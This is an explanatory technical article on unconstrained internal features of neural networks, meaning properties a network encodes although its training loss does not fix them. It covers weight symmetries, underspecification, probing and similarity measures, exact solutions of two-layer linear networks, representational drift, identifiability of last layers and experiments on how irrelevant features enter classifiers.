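# Unconstrained internal features of trained neural networks: how they vary across training runs and what they later affect

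## What a training objective leaves undecided inside a network

Unconstrained internal features are properties of the input that a trained neural network encodes in its internal activity, although its training task did not determine whether, how strongly or in what form it should encode them. A neural network uses a series of layers to turn an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and the pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the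 correct answers in a dataset.

The loss depends on the activations only through the outputs, so the many internal arrangements that give the same outputs also give the same loss. Two networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights may reach almost the same error with different internal features. Differences that had no effect on the original error can affect the error when people fine-tune the networks on new tasks, train other networks to copy them, or run them on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

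Researchers use the word *feature* in several ways. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a function of the input, such as "this sentence contains a certain phrase". *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) treats the activations at one layer as a vector r and defines a feature as a direction w in the same space. The feature's value for an input is the inner product ⟨w, r⟩. These definitions are compatible enough to combine into one, in which a feature is a property of the input that an observer can read from the activations, usually along one direction.

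### How a loss on outputs reaches the inside

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. For weights deep inside the network, the algorithm finds the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. The smallest case that shows the point has one input x, one hidden activation h = w₁x and one output ŷ = w₂h. Suppose the correct output is always 6x, and the loss is L = ½(ŷ − 6x)². Then

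∂L/∂h = (ŷ − 6x)·w₂ and ∂L/∂w₁ = (ŷ − 6x)·w₂·x.

The correction to the hidden activation h is the output error multiplied by the outgoing weight w₂. If w₂ is zero, h can take any value without being corrected. There is also no correction when the output error is zero, which happens whenever the incoming weight w₁ and w₂ satisfy w₁w₂ = 6. The pairs (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−1, −6) all do so and give the same loss, but for the input x = 1 they produce hidden activations of 2, 1 and −1.

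Realistic networks have this freedom many times over. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list changes that leave a network's output exactly as it was for every possible input. One can reorder the neurons in a layer. One can copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a neuron that responds to anything at all, so long as its outgoing weights are zero. Where neurons use the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. (For two-layer networks without nonlinear functions, Braun and colleagues derive the complete set of solutions.)

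Which of these arrangements a network ends up with depends on where it started and the path it took. A *run* is one complete training. Its *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in seed share data, architecture and method. Part of the outcome seems to settle early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes experiments that split one run into several continuations with different random noise. Continuations that branch off early can end in separate regions of weight space with a ridge of higher loss between them, while those that branch off late tend to end in the same low-loss region.

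### Four kinds of unconstrained feature

An internal feature is unconstrained if its presence, strength or form could change without changing the network's error on the training task. Other parts of the network may change to compensate, as when both weights in the small network change from (2, 3) to (1, 6).

Whether a feature is unconstrained depends on the objective, the dataset and the place in the network. For a classifier trained to detect cows in photographs, grass is an optional feature. It becomes required if the classifier is also trained to name the landscape. If developers add a few thousand photographs of cows on beaches to the training data, grass is no longer a reliable sign of a cow. Place matters because a late layer can drop features that an earlier layer needed, and because a language model can need information at one word but not at another.

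Some features have a free form, meaning that the task requires the information but not a particular way of representing it. Suppose a hall light has a switch at each end and is lit when exactly one switch is up. A network that predicts the light has to compute this function, called XOR, and Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that it can do so in more than one way. Its hidden neurons might represent "at least one switch is up" and "both are up", or they might represent "only the first is up" and "only the second is up". The predictions are the same for all four settings of the switches, but the first representation doesn't show which switch is up when only one is, and the second doesn't distinguish both up from both down. Neither can be fully converted into the other, as the paper notes of XOR in general, so the form a network learns can also affect which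 information it keeps.

An irrelevant feature carries no information about the correct output. For a network that reads handwritten digits, ink colour is irrelevant if it is unrelated to which digit was written. The colour is still in the input, and traces of it can remain in later layers because removing them would not lower the error.

Features are redundant when they predict the correct output equally well in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the standard example: if nearly all the cows in the data stand on grass, detecting grass solves the task about as well as detecting the animal's shape, and the error can't be used to determine which of the two a network relies on. The difference appears when a cow is photographed away from grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial recognition service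 labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99 percent confidence, while its top five labels for one picture of a cow on a beach included water and seashore but no animal. These outputs alone don't establish that the service's network relied on a grass feature.

A feature is useful elsewhere if the network does not need it for the output at the position where an observer finds it, but does need it for the output at another position. For example, when a language model reads "The keys to the cabinet are", "the" is a good guess for the word after "to", whether the sentence began with one key or several. After "cabinet", however, the model needs to know that "keys" is plural to predict "are" rather than "is". Rofin and colleagues give a precise definition for models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They call a feature useless for that prediction if some optimal predictor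 of the token does not compute it. In their example from the board game Othello, the contents of some squares do not affect which moves are legal next, though they may matter later in the game.

The term "unconstrained features" has an unrelated meaning in the theory of neural collapse, a regular geometric pattern that a classifier's last-layer activations approach late in training. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced the "unconstrained features model", a mathematical simplification. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains that the model treats those activations as variables to optimise freely, as if no earlier layers produced them.

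### Not rewarded, but still shaped

Even if the error does not depend on unconstrained features, other parts of the training process still affect them.

One is weight decay, which pulls all weights steadily towards zero and amounts to adding a small multiple of w₁² + w₂² to the loss. In the small network, that sum is 13 for the pair (2, 3) and 37 for (1, 6). Among pairs with product 6, it is smallest, at 12, when both weights equal √6 or both equal −√6. Weight decay therefore moves the network along the set of equally accurate solutions towards weights of equal size, but it doesn't determine whether they are both positive or both negative. Because the training objective includes any such penalty, the definition refers only to the error and not to the whole objective.

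Noise can have a similar effect. Adding small random noise of variance σ² to both weights raises the expected squared error by about σ²(w₁² + w₂²)x², which again favours the even split. Adding noise of the same variance to the input raises the error by 36σ² whatever the split, so it doesn't favour any particular one. Braun and colleagues prove corresponding results for two-layer linear networks of any size. The noise in ordinary training comes largely from drawing examples at random and matches neither case exactly, so these results are more a guide to the possible effects of noise than a description of ordinary training.

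A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text. If it learns a circuit for detecting plural subjects because this helps predict verb forms, that circuit also runs at positions where the next word does not depend on whether the subject is plural. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

A training objective can also constrain a feature weakly. Suppose one cow in a hundred stands on sand and the rest stand on grass. A classifier that relies on grass alone misclassifies that cow, so the loss does push towards shape, but only weakly and through few examples. Whether a feature counts as unconstrained therefore depends on how much extra error is treated as negligible. Training can also suppress a feature without removing it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on one property of an object, such as its shape.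 They found that properties irrelevant to the task became harder to decode from the activations than before training, but could still be decoded with better than chance accuracy.

### Underspecification

Machine-learning researchers developed a related concept from the behaviour of finished models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The equation a + b = 6 has infinitely many solutions and provides no basis for choosing among them.

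D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by misleading training data. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the data, so one would expect every well-trained run to rely on them. Underspecification implies that runs differing only in seed should fail in different ways. To test this, the researchers trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times. On ordinary test images, the runs averaged 75.9 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images showed no clear correlation with its accuracy on corrupted ones. Altering the brightness spread the runs out less, with a standard deviation of only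 0.3 points.

Underspecification concerns predictors and is visible where their outputs differ, but unconstrained features also include differences that never affect an output. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, distinguish predictive multiplicity, when equally accurate models disagree about particular inputs, from representational multiplicity, when they represent the same data differently in more than trivial ways. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can add any activity to its layer without changing the network's output. The paper's claim that representational multiplicity always implies some input, perhaps one nobody has tried, on which the models would disagree is therefore too strong.

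Their complaint about the word "underspecification" is better founded. The word implies that a full specification is within reach, but in practice developers correct only the failures they have noticed. The complaint applies even more strongly to internal features, because hardly anyone could write down what the hidden layers of a cow classifier should contain.

### Instruments, and what they do not license

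Most evidence about internal features comes from four instruments, and with each of them it is easy to conclude too much.

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a feature from a network's frozen activations. If it predicts the tense of new sentences well, the activations contain information about tense, but the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still distinguished past from present with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. In a companion experiment, accuracy fell to the low sixties when the networks started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so much of the information had come from the pretrained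 vectors. A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, information can be present without being linearly decodable. A probe's success also doesn't show that it has found the right direction to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors by medical language models, compared two ways of finding directions. They classified the errors about equally well, at 51.2 and 51.5 percent, but their vectors pointed in different directions.

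*Similarity measures* compare whole representations. Much of this work uses the representational similarity matrix, a table of how similar a network's internal responses are for every pair of inputs. If the columns of H hold the activations for each input, the matrix is HᵀH. Rotating all the activations by a matrix R leaves HᵀH unchanged, because (RH)ᵀ(RH) = HᵀRᵀRH = HᵀH, so researchers can compare networks whose individual neurons do not correspond. Other measures, such as SVCCA and CKA, are also unaffected by such rotations. But similar representations under any of these measures do not establish that two networks perform similar computations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that reported an easy and a hard property of its input, both perfectly. The easy property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard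 one for about 5 percent. The network's similarity matrix was very similar to that of a network trained on the easy property alone, and quite different from that of one trained on the hard property alone. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) concludes that comparing activations and comparing outputs each give only a partial view.

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People can often name the directions, and they don't have to decide in advance what to look for. But the autoencoder is itself a trained network with its own seed, so its dictionary isn't a definitive list of the original network's features. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the dictionary's features survive a change of that seed, and the rare and context-specific ones vary most. A feature that appears in one network's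 dictionary but not another's may therefore reflect a difference between the autoencoders rather than between the networks.

*Interventions* change the activations and record what happens to the output. To remove a direction w from the activations r, one subtracts the component along w, which gives r − (⟨w, r⟩/‖w‖²)w. To add a direction v, one replaces r with r + αv, where α sets the strength. If removal leaves the output unchanged, the network may still use the feature, because a second copy or another pathway can compensate. Adding a direction can change behaviour by disturbing several features at once, or through a pathway the network does not ordinarily use, so the change does not reveal the normal mechanism. If removal damages the output, that shows only that this particular network depends on the feature. Removing the grass direction might ruin one cow classifier but not affect an equally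 accurate one that relies on shape because it was trained from a different seed.

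## Exact theory: one function, many internal representations

For most neural networks, nobody can list all the weights that solve a given task, but for two-layer linear networks this is possible. Their output is ŷ = W₂W₁x, where the first-layer weights W₁ map the input x to hidden activations h = W₁x, and the readout weights W₂ map h to the output. Without a nonlinear function between the layers, such a network can compute only what a single matrix could. It still has a hidden layer, though, and we can calculate exactly how much that layer can vary while the outputs stay correct.

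### A weight that the output never uses

Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is trained on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with target 1. Let W₁ be diag(1, g), so that the first hidden neuron copies x₁ and the second computes gx₂. With a readout of (1, 0), the output equals the first neuron's value. The hidden vectors for the two examples are then (1, g) and (1, −g), and the output is 1 for both, whatever g is.

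The cosine of the angle between the two hidden vectors is (1 − g²)/(1 + g²). At g = 0 it is 1, so the network represents the two inputs identically. At g = 1 it is 0, so the vectors are at right angles. At g = 3 it is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. These three networks give the same output for every input, but someone who compared only their similarity matrices would think they did quite different things.

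The gradient of the loss with respect to g is zero, because the output error and the outgoing weight are both zero. Weight decay still multiplies g by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. This decay can be slow. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, g halves about every 69,000 steps.

Suppose developers reuse the network for a new task, in which the target is x₂. They attach a new readout (v₁, v₂) with both weights at zero. Averaged over the two examples, the gradient of the squared-error loss is 0 for v₁ and −g for v₂. If g = 0, the readout gets no gradient, and neither does the first layer, because its gradient is multiplied by the readout weights, which are zero. If g is not zero, v₂ moves towards 1/g and the network learns the task. With the first layer frozen, each small step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηg², so a network with g = 1 learns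 about a hundred times faster than one with g = 0.1. (Small random readout weights would let a trainable first layer move away from g = 0, but slowly at first.) A feature that had no effect on the original task therefore determines how quickly the network learns the next one, or whether it learns it at all.

### Every solution of a two-layer linear network

Braun and colleagues solve the general case. Weights minimise the mean squared error when

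W₂W₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ,

where Σₓₓ is the average of xxᵀ over the training examples and Σᵧₓ the average of yxᵀ. An earlier theorem that they build on guarantees that every local minimum is also a global one, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. In the example, Σₓₓ is the identity matrix and Σᵧₓ is (1, 0), so the condition reduces to W₂W₁ = (1, 0), which holds for any g.

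The condition divides the input space into three parts. Relevant directions are those the best linear prediction of the target depends on. Irrelevant directions vary in the training data but do not help predict the target, and unobserved directions never occur in the training inputs. In the example, x₁ is relevant, x₂ is irrelevant, and a third input that was zero in both training examples would be unobserved.

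Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of ΣᵧₓΣₓₓ⁺, the smallest single matrix that solves the task (the sign ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse). The columns of V span the relevant directions. Every optimal pair of weights then has the form

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W₂ = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − HH⁺).

Q places the relevant information in the hidden layer, and Q⁺ retrieves it. Q can be any matrix that keeps the relevant directions distinct, so the network can rotate the information, stretch it or spread it over the neurons in almost any way. Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input, and the matrices Γ₁ and Γ₂ carry those parts into the hidden layer. H holds the hidden activations for all training inputs, so the term with Γ₃ reads only from hidden directions that no training input occupies. Γ₃ can therefore be any matrix without affecting the training outputs.

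Ψ corrects for irrelevant inputs that leak into the neurons carrying the answer. Suppose one hidden neuron in the example computed x₁ + x₂ and the other computed x₂. The irrelevant input x₂ would have leaked into the first neuron, but a readout of (1, −1) would subtract it and still return x₁. The −1 is Ψ. This correction works only if whatever leaks in is also represented separately elsewhere in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues write this requirement as a comparison of two matrix ranks, which is slightly too weak. If one irrelevant input leaks in and a different one is represented separately, the ranks match but the readout can't subtract the leak. This error doesn't affect the conclusions below.

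Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes within this set by what the weights minimise in addition to the error. In the table, ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and X holds all the training inputs.

| Class of solution | Also minimises | Similarity matrix on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | nearly arbitrary |
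| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique, ONOᵀ |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique, XᵀVSVᵀX |

Least-squares solutions give no response to unobserved directions, but this doesn't restrict how they represent the training inputs. Both minimum-norm classes leave only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer free, and these do not alter the similarity matrix. The matrices N and O come from the singular value decomposition MNOᵀ of the network's outputs on the training set. The matrix ONOᵀ is therefore the square root of the outputs' own similarity matrix, and it depends on the inputs only through the outputs. Minimum-weight-norm solutions mix in the similarity of the inputs. In the worked example every value of g gives a least-squares solution, while only g = 0 has minimum norm in either sense. (The two minimum-norm classes coincide whenever Σₓₓ is the identity.)

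To show how arbitrary hidden activations can be, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network had to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved the task perfectly even though the table of hidden activations, plotted as an image, formed a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix for those weights had plenty of structure but did not reflect the hierarchy. In a minimum-representation-norm solution, the raw activations looked like noise, but the similarity matrix clearly showed the hierarchy.

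This makes it hard to compare networks by their representations. Braun and colleagues let the weights of small networks drift randomly within each class of solution and tested how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The class of solution mattered more than whether the two networks computed the same function. Least-squares networks were the best predictors of networks with a different function, because their hidden layers also carried irrelevant information that the others might contain. Correlations between similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably when at least one network was a least-squares network. They were steady between minimum-norm networks, but a minimum-weight-norm and a minimum-representation-norm network correlated imperfectly even when they computed the same function.

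### What noise and generalisation select

Braun and colleagues test three pressures that might explain why real networks so often have representations that reflect their task, when almost any representation would work.

Random noise of variance σ² on the inputs adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected loss. Only least-squares solutions minimise this term, but it depends on the network's overall function, not on its hidden layer. In the worked example, input noise therefore raises the expected loss by the same amount whatever g is.

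Noise on the weights acts differently. If noise of variance σ² is added to each of the two readout weights in the example, the weight that should be zero no longer is, and some of the irrelevant activity reaches the output. The expected squared error rises by σ²(1 + g²), so the increase is smaller when g is closer to zero. For networks of any size, with the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected loss rises with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise it, and they all share the same similarity matrix.

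A network's hidden activations on the training data give no information about its error on other data. Among all the weights that solve the training task, those that do best on a second dataset differ from a least-squares solution only in how the network responds to input directions absent from the training data, and hidden layers of almost any form can produce that response. The activations do become informative if developers train the network further, as the new readout in the worked example shows.

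### Networks with ReLU neurons

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues start from four changes that never alter the output: reordering, rescaling or duplicating neurons, and adding "nuisance" neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. They also include changes to first-layer weights along input directions absent from the training data, which preserve the outputs only on that data. Such changes are known to account for all the optimal solutions when one network learns to reproduce another. Other settings may allow more changes, so the list gives the minimum freedom a network has.

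They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, starting from small weights. Its similarity matrix showed clear blocks, one for each digit. They then optimised the weights again so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, showed two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. This is a looser demonstration than the linear one, because the output scores could change. In a separate test, however, changes that preserved the outputs exactly also destroyed the blocks in the similarity matrix.

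The results on noise also held in networks trained from eight random starts. Input noise did extra harm only to networks with added weights in unobserved directions. Weight noise did extra harm to networks with rescaled, duplicated or nuisance neurons, though duplication hurt less because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error.

### Representational drift

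The internal representation can also change within a single run, long after the error has stopped falling. Neuroscientists introduced the term *representational drift* for slow changes in neural activity while behaviour stays stable. For example, the piriform cortex, which processes odours, can respond differently to the same smell from day to day even though the animal still identifies it correctly.

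Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out how ordinary training can produce drift. Their linear network learned to reproduce its input, one example at a time, with weight decay, which leaves the optimal weights free only to rotate the hidden layer. Each new example pushes the weights slightly away from the set of optimal solutions, and the loss pulls them back. A single example's gradient has no component along this set when the weights are exactly on it, but it does when they are slightly off it, so the weights return to a slightly different place. Nothing corrects these shifts along the set, so they add up to a random walk.

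Drift is very sensitive to the learning rate η because the sideways steps depend on the weights first being pushed off the set. The drift rate per step grows with η³, so halving η cuts it to an eighth. The model also predicts that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly than those of rare inputs, which matches what experimenters had seen with familiar smells.

Irrelevant features can drive the drift of relevant ones. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) studied several kinds of network that went on learning from a steady stream of data. For a supervised two-layer linear network with k equally strong relevant directions and n − k irrelevant ones, each of small variance v, the drift rate is approximately

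(η³γ⁴/16)·(k − 1)·(k + 2 + (n − k)v/2),

where γ is the weight-decay coefficient. With two relevant directions and a hundred irrelevant ones of variance 0.1, the last bracket is 4 + 5, so the irrelevant inputs more than double the drift even though the output does not depend on them. The reason is easiest to see in another of the networks, which learns to represent the directions of greatest variance in its input. Once it has learned them, a single example changes its weights only if it has both a relevant and an irrelevant part.

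Pashakhanloo also trained a nonlinear network to output a position on a ring from inputs that included irrelevant noise. Each hidden neuron came to respond to a particular stretch of the ring. With further training the neurons swapped stretches, faster when the noise was stronger, but the similarity matrix stayed stable. Different neurons now responded to a given input, but the network still represented the same inputs as similar. This kind of drift would mislead someone who tracks single neurons or keeps using an old probe, but not someone who compares similarity matrices. Similarly, when Braun and colleagues let weights drift across the solution set, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working.

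These calculations assume small, constant learning rates and training that continues long after convergence. Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which should slow drift sharply.

### When equal outputs do fix the last layer

*Identifiability theory* studies which properties of a model its output distribution determines. In the cases discussed so far, the output constrains the hidden layer only a little, but it constrains the last hidden layer a great deal in one large family of models, which includes most language models and many classifiers. In these models, the probability of an output y given an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀu(y)), where f(x) is the vector of last-layer activations and u(y) is a vector of weights belonging to y.

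Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities to all outputs for every input. Then the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs a and b is also the same in both models, and taking logarithms gives

(u(a) − u(b))ᵀf(x) = (u′(a) − u′(b))ᵀf′(x).

If the last layer has M neurons, we can take M such pairs of outputs and write the differences as the columns of two square matrices, L and L′, so that Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), so a single matrix converts the first model's activations into the second's for every input.

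The *diversity condition* requires that such pairs exist, which takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model such as GPT-2 can easily meet it, because it has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons in its last layer. A classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last layer can't, because ten classes give only nine independent differences.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine the geometry of the last layer. Doubling one coordinate of f(x) and halving the same coordinate of every u(y) leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the angles between activation vectors and therefore the similarity matrix. The two models must still share the set of features that a linear probe could read from the last layer, provided a separate probe is fitted to each model.

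*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models' last layers to differ in size. Two models with the same output distribution must then match, up to a linear map, only in the part of the activations that the output vectors act on. Components at right angles to that part can be anything, like the neuron with weight g in the worked example. The title refers to the paper's result that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same output distribution have a given linear regularity or none do. An example of such a regularity is the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

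Separately trained models never match exactly, and the guarantee does not hold for near-matches. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions that is zero when they are equal. They built pairs of models that assigned the same most likely output to every input but arranged the clusters of activations in a different order. As they lengthened the output vectors u(y), both models became more confident and gave almost no probability to the remaining outputs, whose probabilities differed between the models. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for activations that are linear transformations of each other, stayed at about 0.001 or lower.

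Something similar happened in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset with only two neurons in the last layer. The cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one run, and between those for automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the two models' representations was only 0.55. The KL divergence was about 1.1, so their output distributions were not close either. The pair therefore shows that equally good models can differ internally, but doesn't show this for models with nearly identical outputs. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar distributions and more similar representations.

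A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two models' logits, the scores f(x)ᵀu(y) before conversion into probabilities, differ by a small enough amount on average, their last layers must be nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits if no output has a probability below some value τ, but only loosely. The upper limit on the squared logit distance is 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million. This matters for distillation, which commonly minimises the KL divergence between student and teacher.

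All these results concern the last layer. Extending them to earlier ones is an open problem, as Nielsen and colleagues noted in 2025.

### Which solutions training reaches

Training does not necessarily find every solution that exists. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains recurrent networks one after another on the same task and penalises each for activity that is linearly predictable from the activity of earlier networks. The later networks solved the task in ways that standard training had not found, with different internal dynamics and a less linear encoding of the task's variables.

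Braun and colleagues deliberately leave the learning algorithm out of their analysis. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) include it for deep linear networks in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. The matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant if training follows the average gradient in infinitely small steps, without weight decay. The random starting weights set its value, so runs with different seeds generally end with different hidden layers.

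Ordinary training takes finite steps, each using a few examples. Ziyin and Chuang approximate the effect of this as a small added penalty on the squared gradients of single examples. Suppose the targets in the worked example contain random errors of variance σ². The gradient on the unused readout weight is then the error times gx₂, so the penalty contains the term σ²g², which is smallest at g = 0. Without errors in the targets, every gradient is zero and the penalty doesn't affect g.

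For deep linear networks with noisy targets, Ziyin and Chuang prove that, among the optimal weights, those with the lowest penalty have hidden layers that are unique up to rotation and scale. This holds even for networks of different depth and width whose inputs are different invertible transformations of the same data. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment consistent with this result, in which two deep linear networks trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST digits learned aligned representations in every pair of layers.

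Weight decay breaks this agreement between networks with differently transformed inputs, because the solution it favours depends on the inputs. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' uniqueness result, which concerns networks trained on the same data. Each of the two pressures picks out a single similarity matrix, but the two matrices may differ.

The proof requires that the errors in the targets be independent of the inputs. It also identifies where the penalised loss is lowest but doesn't show that training gets there. Ziyin and Chuang list ways training may fail to do so, such as stopping at a saddle point or becoming unstable before reaching a sharply curved minimum. For real nonlinear models, they cite alignment scores of around 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment.

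## Controlled experiments: how irrelevant and redundant features enter a classifier

Exact theory describes what a hidden layer could contain once a network has solved its task, but not which features training will produce. For nonlinear networks, researchers mostly find this out by experiment. Natural photographs make it hard to isolate causes because many of their properties occur together, such as cows and grass, or daylight and bright colours. Researchers therefore build artificial datasets in which they control which properties predict the label, and how reliably. If they change only these relationships and the network's features change too, they know the cause. But they also choose how often each property occurs and how easy it is to detect, so their results do not show how common an effect is in natural data. The main ideas come from experiments published between 2020 and 2024, mostly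 on small networks and image classifiers, and there is still little evidence from larger models.

### Features left over from random weights

Hermann and Lampinen made two sets of images. In the Navon dataset, each image shows a large letter (the shape) built out of small copies of a different letter (the texture). In the Trifeature dataset, each image shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one property while the others varied independently of it. They fitted linear probes for every property before and after training.

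The probes did well even on untrained networks. They identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60 percent accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing among 23 letters. Accuracy was about 25 percent for an untrained ResNet-50. The probes decoded colour perfectly from both networks. Random weights mix the input without selecting anything from it, and enough different mixtures together preserve much of what was in it.

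Training raised the probes' accuracy on the property that the network had to name and partly suppressed the others. Irrelevant properties were harder to decode from AlexNet's later layers than from earlier ones, but this was already true before training, so it isn't evidence that a trained network filters them out layer by layer. The experiments don't isolate why training suppresses irrelevant features, though the limited width of the layers may be part of the reason. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed AlexNet's fully connected hidden layers to 95 or 29 neurons, and they leave open what wider layers would have kept.

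### Features that training adds

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that ordinary training can strengthen a network's response to irrelevant features, not just leave it in place. Irrelevant features carry no information about the label. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from horses, and both animals stand on grass equally often in the training photographs. Grass is irrelevant here, whereas in the earlier shortcut example it predicted "cow".

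In the paper's model, each input is a sum of core and background features:

x = Σ y·zⱼmⱼ (core) + Σ zⱼmⱼ.

The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a horse. Each mⱼ is a direction in the input, at right angles to all the others, and each strength zⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The core features change sign with the label, so they are enough to predict it perfectly. The background features are independent of the label, and a simple linear map could separate them from the core features. These three properties rule out the usual explanations for failure on new data.

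The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output weight, whose sign determines whether the neuron counts towards "cow" or "horse". When a photograph activates a "cow" neuron and the network is not yet confident enough about that photograph, training adds a small multiple of the input to the neuron's input weights if the animal is a cow and subtracts it if the animal is a horse. Photographs that leave the neuron inactive do not change its weights, because an inactive ReLU passes no gradient back.

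By chance, some of these neurons start out responding slightly more to cows. Their core weights then grow quickly because both kinds of update push the same way: a horse's core features are negative, so subtracting them has the same effect as adding a cow's. Soon the neuron fires for most cows and few horses, and this imbalance lets the grass in. The push on the weight for background feature j is proportional to

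E[(1_cow − 1_horse)·1_active·zⱼ],

where each 1 stands for an indicator that equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. Suppose the two classes are equally common, zⱼ averages 0.5, and the neuron is active for 90 percent of cows and 10 percent of horses. Cows then contribute 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, horses take away 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the net push is 0.2. A linear unit has no inactive state, so the contributions of the two classes cancel.

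| Unit and feature | Push from cows | Push from horses | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU neuron, core | +0.225 | +0.025 | 0.25 |
| ReLU neuron, background | +0.225 | −0.025 | 0.2 |
| Linear unit, core | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| Linear unit, background | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The ReLU neuron therefore learns about grass at 80 percent of the speed at which it learns a core feature of the same average strength. (This calculation treats the neuron's activity as independent of any single background feature, which is reasonable when there are many. It also implies that a background feature with an average of zero would get no push.)

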